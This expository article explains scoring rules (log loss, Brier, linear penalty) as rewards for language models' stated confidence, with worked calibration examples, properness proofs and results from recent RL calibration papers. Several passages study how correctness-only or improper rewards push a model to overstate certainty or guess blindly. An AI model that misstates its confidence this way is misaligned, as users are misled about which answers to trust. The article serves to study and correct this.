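# Log, quadratic and linear penalties as training rewards for stated confidence

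## Stated confidence, calibration and the three penalties

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a stated probability based on what then happened. Scoring rules can grade forecasts such as "70% chance of rain", which no single day can prove right or wrong. They began in meteorology, and economists later adopted them to elicit people's beliefs. Machine learning also uses them for training. A neural network outputs a probability, or a language model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is correct. The formula scores that probability once the outcome is known, and training adjusts the system to improve later scores. Three formulas are common: the log loss, the quadratic penalty (or Brier score) and the linear penalty. Each gives a smaller penalty for 90% than for 60% when the event happens. They differ in how heavily they penalize mistakes, which affects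 the confidence they train a system to state.

Suppose a system answers 100 factual questions, attaches a confidence of 90% to every answer, and gets 75 right. The 90% is its stated confidence, written q = 0.9. The outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence can also concern an outside event, such as rain tomorrow, in which case y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can directly observe p, the true probability that y = 1. The simplest assumption for the 100 questions is that each answer had a 75% chance of being right.

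A user who trusted the 90% would expect ten errors but get 25. This is overconfidence, meaning that stated confidence exceeds the frequency of being right, here by 15 percentage points. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each answer had an independent 90% chance of being right, the number of right answers would vary around 90 with a standard deviation of 3, and 75 is five standard deviations below that. A shorter test would give much weaker evidence. For example, a system with a true 90% chance of being right on each of ten answers gets eight or fewer right about one time in four.

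### Calibration and what it leaves out

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives cases a probability of 80%, 80% of them come true. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines calibration through an imaginary weather forecaster who states the chance of rain each day over a conceptually infinite run of days. For each probability, we find the proportion of rainy days among those on which his forecast was close to that probability. If he is calibrated, a plot of these proportions against the forecasts is the diagonal.

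Real records are finite, so in practice one sorts the cases into groups with similar stated confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes, for each group, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · |confidence_k − accuracy_k|

where n_k is the number of cases in group k and n the total. The system that says 90% throughout has only one group, and its ECE is 0.15. (With more varied forecasts the figure depends partly on how one draws the groups.)

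That system could reduce its ECE to zero by stating 75% every time, without learning anything about any of the questions. Its confidence would then be perfectly calibrated but would not help a user who has time to check only some of the answers, because the 25 wrong answers would have the same stated confidence as the 75 right ones. A weather forecaster can do the same with the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. If he looks up how often it rains in April and announces that figure every April morning, he is calibrated in the long run, but his forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

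So a forecast also has to separate likely cases from unlikely ones. A second system might also get 75 of the 100 questions right, but with a stated confidence of 95% on 60 of them, of which 57 are right, and 45% on the other 40, of which 18 are right. Its ECE is also zero, but its confidence is much more useful, because a user who checks the 40 low-confidence answers will find 22 of the 25 errors.

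The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For the second system there are 75 × 25 = 1,875 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,254 of them and ties in 567, which gives an AUROC of 0.82. A system that states the same confidence every time scores 0.5.

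Neither AUROC nor ECE can replace the other. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the second system halved all its confidences, to 47.5% and 22.5%, its AUROC would stay at 0.82 while its ECE rose from zero to 0.375.

### The three penalties

ECE and AUROC are calculated over a batch of forecasts. Training usually uses a separate score for each forecast as its outcome comes in, and a penalty provides that score. The linear penalty is the absolute difference |y − q|, and the quadratic penalty is its square, (y − q)². The log loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not.

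If a forecast gives rain a probability of 0.8 and it rains, the linear penalty is 0.2, the quadratic penalty is 0.2² = 0.04 and the log loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. If the day stays dry, the penalties are 0.8, 0.8² = 0.64 and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. Differences in raw size should not be given much weight, because the units are arbitrary. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change which forecast does best under it. The linear and quadratic penalties cannot exceed 1, while the log loss has no upper limit, and no rescaling removes this difference between bounded and unbounded penalties.

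A penalty is a score to keep low, and a reward is the same score with its sign reversed. The literature uses both conventions. The forecaster maximises her score in Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) and minimises it in Waghmare and Ziegel. Adding a constant makes no difference, so a reward of 1 − (y − q)² gives the same incentive as a penalty of (y − q)².

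Before the outcome is known, a forecaster can only consider the expected penalty, which is the sum of each outcome's penalty times its probability. For a stated confidence of 0.9 and a true probability of 0.75, the expected quadratic penalty is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21. The average over the 100 questions is also 0.21, because 75 answers incur a penalty of 0.01 and 25 incur 0.81. The table compares this average with those for other ways of stating confidence, given the same number of right answers.

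| Stated confidence (75 of 100 right) | ECE | AUROC | Linear | Quadratic | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.655 |
| 75% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| 95% on 60 answers, 45% on 40 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.255 | 0.128 | 0.394 |
| The same, with each confidence halved | 0.375 | 0.82 | 0.503 | 0.283 | 0.768 |

In the quadratic and log columns, the average penalty falls when the system corrects its overconfidence, and falls again when the system distinguishes its good answers from its doubtful ones. The linear column ranks the first two rows in the wrong order because the linear penalty is not proper, meaning that stating the true probability may not give the lowest expected penalty.

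For the quadratic penalty one can write the two virtues as separate terms. Group the cases by stated confidence q, let f be the frequency of right answers within a group, and let b be the overall base rate. Then

average penalty = average of (q − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, which is subtracted, is the credit for separating cases, and the third depends only on how hard the questions were for the system. For the system that always says 90%, the terms are 0.0225, 0 and 0.1875, giving 0.21. For the system that says 95% or 45%, they are 0, 0.06 and 0.1875, giving 0.1275.

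Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, illustrated the score with ten actual forecasts of rain. His version adds the squared differences for both classes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the penalty used here. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, one who said 20% every time 0.44, and one who said 0% every time 0.6. The real forecasts scored 0.19. Ten cases are few, but the comparison favours the constant 30%, since it relies on a frequency that, as Brier remarked, nobody knew beforehand. He also wrote that calibration, a good match between forecast and observed probabilities, is "not sufficient" to show how useful the forecasts are, because one must also know how often the forecaster uses each probability. In general, the most useful forecasts are close to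 0% or 100%.

### Where the penalties came from

Brier, who worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, complained that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging", or forecasting what would score well instead of what they expected. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the log score to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992) grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. They credit the first clear statement of the general condition for honest forecasting to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who also designed the programming language Lisp. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual probabilities, and then so that he also carries out the experiments his client would want. His solution was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the client's business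 and add a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy also acknowledged that a reader named Gleason had found an error affecting the case of just two possible weathers, which McCarthy never pursued. The quadratic and log penalties do not depend on that case of his theorem, since a short calculation checks each of them directly. The linear penalty comes from an everyday measure of error, which Brehmer and Gneiting identify with what machine-learning researchers call the mean absolute error.

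### A loss to differentiate and a reward to earn

Brier and McCarthy had in mind a person who knows the rule and decides what to say, but a neural network makes no such decision. Its output depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, and a penalty affects that output only through the procedure that changes the weights. There are two quite different procedures for changing them.

In the first, the network computes the probability q itself, from its input, through a long chain of smooth arithmetic. The penalty is a formula in q, and q is a formula in the weights, so calculus gives the slope of the penalty with respect to every weight. The training algorithm moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, then goes on to the next cases. A penalty used this way is a differentiated loss. Waghmare and Ziegel explain why one can expect this method to find good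 probabilities. If a penalty is strictly proper, meaning that the true probability is the only best report, then its average over all possible data is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real ones. Minimising the average over a large sample should therefore come close. With the log loss, this is the method of maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Language models get their basic training this way. At each position in a text, the network gives a probability to every possible next fragment and incurs the log loss on the one that follows.

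The second procedure applies when a language model writes out its confidence. Asked for the capital of Australia and how sure it is, the model might write "Canberra, 80%". It generates the "80" like any other text, by drawing fragments at random according to the probabilities it has computed for them. The stated confidence need not match the probability the model computed for the word "Canberra", which could be 0.6 even if the model writes 80% or 95%. A grading program reads the stated number, checks the answer and calculates a reward. Under 1 − (y − q)², a stated 80% receives a reward of 0.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong.

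That reward cannot be differentiated through the written number, because the number is drawn at random and no smooth formula links it to the weights. The training algorithm has to work by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The model writes one or more responses, the program scores each one, and the algorithm changes the weights so that responses with higher rewards become more probable. A differentiated loss indicates for every case whether q should go up or down, even if the network has never output any other value, whereas a reward gives information only about the numbers that the model actually writes. If the model writes 90% every time, the algorithm has no 75% response to reinforce, even if 75% would earn more.

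Much reinforcement learning of language models uses a simpler reward that ignores confidence. This correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets the right answer three times. The algorithm then makes text like the three correct attempts more probable and text like the five wrong ones less probable. This training needs only a program that can check the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

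Under this reward, the system with 75 right answers out of 100 earns an average of 0.75 whether it states 90%, 75% or 10% confidence. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the system states near certainty or offers it as a guess. Admitting that it does not know also earns 0, so the system does better by guessing blindly, which earns 0.05 on average if the guess has one chance in twenty of being right.

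## Which penalties make an honest report the best report

A reward that depends only on correctness gives a system no incentive to state one confidence rather than another. A penalty that depends on the stated confidence does, but the incentive may be to state the wrong number. For a given true probability p, the penalty favours whichever report q makes the expected penalty smallest. In the literature, the report q = p is called honest, which implies nothing about the system's motives.

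### The best report under each penalty

Under the quadratic penalty, a predictor incurs (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The derivative of the expected quadratic penalty with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected penalty falls until q reaches p and then rises. Rewriting the expected penalty as (q − p)² + p(1 − p) gives the same minimum, because only the first term depends on q.

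For the log loss the expected penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

with derivative −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The denominator is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so the derivative again has the sign of q − p, and q = p is again the only minimum. Both penalties are therefore strictly proper.

For the linear penalty the expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

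The expected linear penalty is a straight line in q with slope 1 − 2p. If p exceeds 1/2, the line slopes down, so the best report is 1; if p is below 1/2, it slopes up, so the best report is 0. When p is exactly 1/2, the line is flat and all reports tie. The table gives the expected penalties when p = 0.7.

| Stated confidence q | Linear | Quadratic | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
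| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

A predictor with a 70% chance of being right lowers its expected linear penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by reporting 100% instead of 70%. With a 51% chance, the penalty falls only from 0.4998 to 0.49, but the best report is still 100%.

The linear penalty does not generally make the honest report the best one, even though it measures a distance. The honest report minimises |p − q|, but the penalty can only use the distance from the outcome, |y − q|, and averaging that over the two outcomes does not give |p − q|.

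The calibrated system in the earlier example states 95% on 60 answers (57 right) and 45% on 40 (18 right). If it states 100% and 0% instead, its average linear penalty falls from 0.255 to 0.21, but its ECE rises from zero to 0.21. Users then see three wrong answers stated with 100% confidence and 18 right answers stated with 0% confidence.

The linear score also rewards overconfidence in forecasts of a quantity. Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead in the first half of 2000. Each came from five runs of a weather model with different starting conditions. The runs agreed too closely. Their typical spread was 2.13 millibars, while the typical error of their average was 3.30. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of runs into a bell curve, multiplied its width by a factor r, and looked for the r that gave the best average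 score. Since the spread was too small, a sensible score should favour an r above 1. For four proper scores, including the quadratic and the log, the best r was between 1.62 and 2.41. For the linear score, which rewards the height of the curve at the observed value, the best r was 0.05, which would shrink the already narrow spread to a twentieth of its size.

### Convex curves and their tangents

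Many other penalties are proper, and one theorem describes them all. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, McCarthy's 1956 result covered any finite number of outcomes, Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to densities on the real line in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it. The statistician L. J. Savage gave his own version in 1971, which he called "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous.

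For a yes-or-no event the construction works as follows, with scores as rewards. Draw a convex curve G above the range of probabilities from 0 to 1. Convex means that a straight line between any two points of the curve never passes below it. To score a report q, draw the tangent to the curve at q and extend it to both edges. The reward is the tangent's height at the right edge if the event happens, and its height at the left edge if it does not:

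reward if the event happens = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

reward if it does not = G(q) − qG′(q)

where G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q.

Suppose the true probability is p. The expected reward for a report is p times its tangent's height at the right edge plus 1 − p times its height at the left edge, which equals the tangent's height at p. A convex curve never passes below its tangents, so no tangent can be higher than G(p) at that point. The tangent for the honest report touches the curve at p and reaches G(p), so honesty earns the highest possible expected reward. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other tangent is lower at p and the rule is strictly proper.

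The argument also runs backwards. Under any scoring rule, each report q has an expected reward that is a straight line when one plots it against p. At each p, mark the highest point that any of these lines reaches. The marks form a convex curve, as the upper edge of a set of straight lines always does. If the rule is proper, the line for the report q reaches that edge at p = q, so it touches the curve there. Every proper rule therefore has a convex curve behind it. (At a corner, several lines touch the curve without crossing it, and any of them can serve as the tangent.)

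For the quadratic rule, the curve is G(q) = −q(1 − q), a parabola that starts at 0, dips to −0.25 in the middle and returns to 0. At q = 0.7 its height is −0.21 and its slope is 0.4. The tangent there reaches −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09 at p = 1 and −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49 at p = 0. These are −(0.3)² and −(0.7)², the quadratic penalties for a report of 70% with the sign reversed. The tangent at 0.9 has a height of −0.25 at p = 0.7, which matches the 0.25 in the table. It lies 0.04 below the curve, which is the expected penalty that miscalibration adds when the report is 90% and the truth is 70%.

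For the log rule, the curve is G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the negative of Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Its slope is ln(q/(1 − q)), and the tangent at q meets the two edges at ln q and ln(1 − q). The curve steepens without limit near 0 and 1, so the rule's penalties are unlimited. Gneiting and Raftery's form of the theorem allows a reward of minus infinity, but only when the forecaster gave zero probability to what happened.

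The linear rule fails the construction. The line for a report q runs from −q at p = 0 to −(1 − q) at p = 1, and all these lines cross at p = 1/2. Their upper edge is a V, with the line for q = 0 as its left arm and the line for q = 1 as its right arm. The line for q = 0.7 touches the V only at the corner, so it lies below the V at p = 0.7.

The zero-one score has the same V, raised by 1, but is proper. It gives a reward of 1 if the outcome the forecaster considered more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes 70% gets the same reward for stating 70% as for stating 100%. Her honest report ties with others for best, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The correctness reward is an extreme case. Its curve is the straight line G(p) = p, which is its own tangent everywhere, so all reports tie.

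### Dividing by the length of the forecast

Dividing the reward by the length of the forecast vector repairs the linear rule. The forecast is the vector (q, 1 − q), and the true probabilities are the vector (p, 1 − p). The linear reward is the forecast's component for the outcome that occurred, so the expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), the dot product of the two vectors. A dot product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A forecaster can therefore raise the expected reward either by pointing the forecast closer to the direction of the true probabilities or by making it longer. Moving toward certainty lengthens the forecast, from 0.71 at (0.5, 0.5) to 1 at (1, 0).

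The spherical score removes this advantage by dividing the reward by the forecast's length, √(q² + (1 − q)²). The expected reward then depends only on the angle between the forecast and the true probabilities. It is largest when both point the same way, which happens only at q = p. The figures for p = 0.7 are below.

| Stated confidence q | Expected linear reward | Length of forecast | Expected spherical reward |
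|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.906 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.000 | 0.700 |

The same division works for any number of outcomes. The quadratic score corrects by subtraction instead. In Gneiting and Raftery's notation, it is twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the squared length of the forecast, minus 1. Both corrections depend on the whole forecast, including the probabilities of outcomes that did not happen. The log score needs no such correction. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by José Bernardo that, for densities and under some regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the value the forecast gives to the actual outcome.

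### Why absolute error gives a median

Absolute error makes an honest report the best report when the question asks for a median. Suppose the outcome is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and the penalty is the distance between that number and the predictor's report r. Raising r by a small amount d lowers the penalty by d if the temperature turns out higher than r, and raises it by d if the temperature turns out lower. Raising r therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the temperature is more likely than not to be above r, so the best report is the median. With squared error, the same small change in r affects the penalty in proportion to the distance between r and the outcome, so the best report is the mean.

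A yes-or-no event can be coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If its probability is 0.7, its mean is 0.7 and its median is 1. The expected quadratic penalty is lowest at the mean, a report of 70%, while the expected linear penalty is lowest at the median, a report of 100%. The linear penalty therefore rewards an honest report of the median, but that median shows only whether the probability is above or below 50%.

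Penalizing overestimates and underestimates at different rates does not help, because the best report on a yes-or-no event is still always 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a family of rules of this kind elicits any chosen quantile, with absolute error eliciting the median. For example, penalizing underestimates nine times as much per unit as overestimates elicits the value that the outcome will stay below 90% of the time. For a yes-or-no event, this nine-to-one penalty moves the point at which the best report jumps from 0 to 1 from p = 0.5 to p = 0.1.

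### Scoring against a success rate

The median becomes more useful when the outcome can take many values. A language model can attempt the same question many times, and one can compare its stated confidence with the fraction of attempts that were right. If the chance of success is 0.7 and there are 16 attempts, the chance of 10 or fewer successes is 34% and the chance of 12 or more is 45%, so the median is 11. The best report under a linear penalty is then 11/16, or about 0.69, which is close to the honest report of 0.7.

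The match is rougher with fewer attempts. With eight attempts, the median is 6 successes, so the best report is 75%. With a single attempt, the best report is 100% again. For n attempts, the median number of successes is np rounded up or down, so the best report is within 1/n of p.

A linear penalty on the success rate works least well near certainty. With eight attempts at a question, if the chance p of a right answer exceeds 0.917, eight right answers are more likely than not, and the best report is 100%. With 16 attempts, the threshold is 0.958. The penalty can therefore favour complete certainty on questions that the system gets wrong up to 8% of the time with eight attempts, or 4% with 16. A quadratic penalty avoids this problem because its best report is the mean of the success rate, which is exactly p for any number of attempts.

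In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a linear penalty on a target of this kind. They were addressing a problem with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. When they trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with only a correctness reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although many of its answers were still wrong. They argue that adding a calibration reward to the correctness reward creates a conflict, because in an overconfident model whose more confident answers tend to be right, the weight changes that raise accuracy also raise confidence, while calibration requires lower confidence.

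Their method keeps the two apart. The model makes eight attempts at each problem and writes a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. The correctness reward affects only the training of the reasoning and the answer, and a separate reward affects only the training of the confidence. That second reward is −|q − T|, where the target T is a blend:

T = λ × (share of the eight attempts that were right) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this attempt was right, 0 if not).

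They set λ to 0.5. If six of the eight attempts are right, the target is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The blend is a compromise because the group's success rate is steadier than a single outcome but is the same for all eight attempts, so on its own it cannot teach the model to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

To support using the group rate, Ma and colleagues calculate how noisy the training signal is. The slope of an absolute difference is always +1 or −1. When reports are scored against single outcomes, the slope flips between these values at random, with a variance of 4p(1 − p), or 0.84 at p = 0.7. When they are scored against the group rate, the slope stays constant, if one treats that rate as equal to p. The same calculation shows that the average slope under single outcomes is 1 − 2p, which does not depend on the report and therefore makes the linear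 penalty improper. Moving from single outcomes to a rate thus changes which report is best, as well as reducing noise.

On five sets of competition-style mathematics problems, the untrained model averaged 46.4% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.435 for its stated confidence. Training on correctness alone gave 57.4% and 0.372, and the new method gave 60.8% and 0.128. RLCR, which adds a quadratic penalty to the correctness reward, reached 56.5% and 0.139. The new method also brought gains on code-writing problems. On one test, ECE fell from 0.393 under correctness training to 0.223 at almost the same accuracy. The new method was still not well calibrated on every test. Its ECE was 0.188 on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, and 0.367 in a smaller-scale test with Llama 3.1 8B.

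Much of the gain seems to come from keeping the rewards separate. When Ma and colleagues removed that separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, correctly object that this reward is not proper, so it does not necessarily give a model an incentive to be well calibrated. Ma and colleagues' theorem that separately trained confidence settles at the model's success rate therefore does not apply to their own reward, because the theorem assumes a strictly proper rule.

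λ determines how far the best report departs from the truth. Suppose the model solves a problem 70% of the time and cannot tell which of its attempts are right. At λ = 0.5, right attempts have targets of at least 9/16 and wrong ones have targets of at most 7/16. The best report is the median target, 0.81, which falls among the right attempts. The table lists such calculations beside the results Ma and colleagues obtained for each λ.

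| λ | Best report when p = 0.7 | Measured accuracy | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single outcome only) | 1.00 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 (group rate only) | 0.75 | 60.5% | 0.209 |

Measured calibration was worse in the settings where the best report is more honest. This does not refute the derivation, for two reasons. At λ = 0, a model that states only 0% or 100% has an ECE equal to the share of answers it misjudges, so it can reach 0.138 by judging 86% of its answers correctly. ECE is therefore a weak test of whether a model reports probabilities honestly. At λ = 1, calibration was poor mainly on hard problems. The ECE was only 0.038 on MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, but 0.433 on the 2025 AIME, where almost all of it was overconfidence. The derivation assumes the model knows its success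 rate, and this model probably misjudged its rate on problems harder than most of those it had trained on.

Ma and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether the linear penalty itself helped, because they varied the target and the separation of the two rewards but did not replace the absolute difference with a squared one while keeping the rest of the method. For the 70% problem, the blended target has a mean of 0.7 for every λ, so a squared difference would always make 0.7 the best report.

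## What a confident error costs under each penalty

A strictly proper penalty makes the true probability the best report, but properness does not determine how much worse other reports are. The three penalties differ most on confident errors, which are wrong predictions made with a stated confidence near 1.

| Stated confidence in a wrong prediction | Stated doubt | Linear | Quadratic | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
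| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The linear and quadratic penalties barely change between the last two rows, because both are already close to their maximum of 1. The log penalty for a wrong prediction is −ln(1 − q), where 1 − q is the stated doubt. Each tenfold cut in stated doubt adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to this penalty, however small the doubt already is.

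Raising a stated confidence from 99% to 99.9% lowers the penalty slightly if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. Under log loss, the penalty falls by 0.009 or rises by 2.3, so the change reduces the expected penalty only if the chance of error is below 0.39%. Under the quadratic penalty, it falls by 0.0001 or rises by 0.018, and the threshold is 0.55%. Both thresholds lie between 0.1% and 1%, the chances of error implied by the two confidences, as they must if the honest report is to have the lowest expected penalty.

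### The expected cost of a misstated probability

When the true probability is p, stating q instead of p raises the expected quadratic penalty by (p − q)². This increase is the only part of the expected penalty that depends on q.

For the log loss, subtracting the expected penalty for stating p from the expected penalty for stating q gives

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Under the log penalty, stating q when the true probability is p raises the expected penalty by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the stated ones. This increase is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. For p = 0.99 and q = 0.999, its two terms are −0.009 and 0.023, which sum to 0.014. Under the quadratic penalty, the same misstatement raises the expected penalty by 0.009², or about 0.00008.

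| True p | Stated q | Quadratic cost | Log cost | Log cost ÷ quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0100 | 0.0204 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.0225 | 0.0923 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.981 | 0.00008 | 0.0026 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.00008 | 0.0141 | 174 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 | infinite | infinite |

A short approximation explains the pattern. When q is close to p, the slope of the expected log loss, (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), is nearly (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), and adding it up from p to q gives a cost of about

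(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)).

For a small error, the log cost is approximately the quadratic cost divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. At p = 0.5 the divisor is 0.5, so the error costs twice as much under the log penalty. At p = 0.01 or 0.99 the divisor is 0.0198, so it costs about 50 times as much. Part of that factor comes from the arbitrary units. Doubling the quadratic penalty makes the two costs equal at p = 0.5 but leaves a factor of about 25 at p = 0.99, and no rescaling can make them equal at both.

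The approximation holds only when the error is small compared with both p and 1 − p. Stating 99.9% when the true probability is 99% implies a 0.1% chance of being wrong instead of 1%, and the actual increase in expected log loss is more than three times the approximate one. Overstating a true 99% by 0.9 percentage points also raises expected log loss about five times as much as understating it by the same amount, while the expected quadratic penalty rises equally in both cases.

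Both penalties thus make honesty optimal, and they differ only in how heavily they penalize dishonesty or ignorance. Ignorance here means stating calibrated confidence without separating risky cases from safe ones. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 machines each have a 10% chance of failing today and the rest cannot fail. A system that cannot tell them apart states 1% for every machine and is calibrated. If it learns which machines are at risk and states 10% for those and 0% for the others, its expected quadratic penalty falls by 9%, from 0.0099 to 0.0090. Its expected log loss falls by 42%, from 0.056 to 0.033.

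### Scoring only what happened

Researchers disagree about whether log loss should be this sensitive. One of the main arguments for it is that the log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, credits Shuford and colleagues with a 1966 proof that no other proper rule is local when there are more than two options. With two options every rule is local, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. The argument therefore doesn't help to choose a penalty for a model that states a single confidence in its own answer, though it does apply to a network that gives a probability to every possible next word.

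Bickel's practical concern is fairness. Suppose Ann gives 60% to the right answer of a four-option exam question and 40% to one wrong answer, while Ben gives 52% to the right answer and 16% to each of the others. With the squared differences summed over all four options, as in Brier's original score, Ann's penalty is 0.320 and Ben's is 0.307. Ben's penalty is lower even though he gave the right answer less probability. Under log loss Ann does better, with a penalty of 0.51 to Ben's 0.65.

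Such reversals occur in practice. Bickel rescored the answers of 1,030 students from five years of a Stanford decision analysis course, whose 15-question exam uses log scoring. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped at least 21% in rank under quadratic scoring, but the rank correlation between the two methods on total marks was 0.991. Because the effect nearly vanished over 15 questions, it is a weak reason to prefer log loss in training, which averages the penalty over far more cases.

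Bayesian statistics provides a stronger argument for the log penalty. If each forecast takes account of earlier outcomes, a forecaster's total log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. If her total is 2.3 lower than a rival's, she gave that sequence ten times as much probability. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the odds in her favour by ten, regardless of the probabilities either forecaster gave to outcomes that did not occur. According to Bickel, only the log score is consistent with this way of weighting forecasters.

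Du (2020) concludes that evaluations should always include the log score, because the nonlocal alternatives have no comparably direct meaning for decision support. He adds that a smooth change of variable, such as forecasting the logarithm of a river's flow instead of the flow itself, does not affect how the log score ranks forecasters. The change shifts every forecaster's log score by the same amount, but it may reverse their order under the other rules he considers.

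In textbook theory, scientists should choose the experiment with the highest expected utility, but they rarely know how useful their results will be. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that choosing the experiment with the most expected Shannon information is a special case of maximizing expected utility, under a constraint on the utility function that he considered reasonable. This makes log loss a natural penalty for someone who wants knowledge but doesn't yet know how they will use it.

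These results assume locality, but one can reject that assumption. Someone could reasonably think Ann's 40% on a single wrong answer was a worse mistake than Ben's three 16% guesses. For continuous quantities, the log score is also unique only under a strict definition of locality. Ehm and Gneiting (2011) let the score depend on the forecast curve very near the outcome, which allows rules that use the curve's slope and curvature. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) describe a large class of these rules in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*.

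### Ruling out a false option

Philosophers also use scoring rules to define how far a person's degrees of belief, or credences, are from the truth. Most of them use the Brier score. Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, object that this penalty can rise when someone learns something true and not at all misleading.

In their example, a detective knows that Tom, Dick or Harry committed a murder. Tom did it, but her credences are 1/7 for Tom and 3/7 for each of the others. She then finds proof that Harry is innocent, which has no bearing on which of the other two did it. Bayesian updating preserves the ratio of her credences in Tom and Dick, so her credences become 1/4 for Tom, 3/4 for Dick and 0 for Harry. Her Brier penalty, summed over the three suspects, rises from 1.10 to 1.125, while her log loss falls from 1.95 to 1.39. The Brier penalty rises because her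 credence in Dick grows from 3/7 to 3/4, which adds more squared error than the changes for Tom and Harry remove.

Lewis and Fallis extend the case to any number of false options, each with three times the credence of the true one. The table applies their formula to an inquiry that starts with ten false options and rules them out one at a time.

| False options left | Credence in the truth | Brier penalty | Log loss |
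|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/31 | 1.030 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1.055 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 1.102 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1.125 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The inquirer gets further from the truth, as measured by the Brier score, at every step except the last. Much of science consists of ruling out false hypotheses, usually without reaching the last step, so Lewis and Fallis conclude that the Brier score does not measure accuracy.

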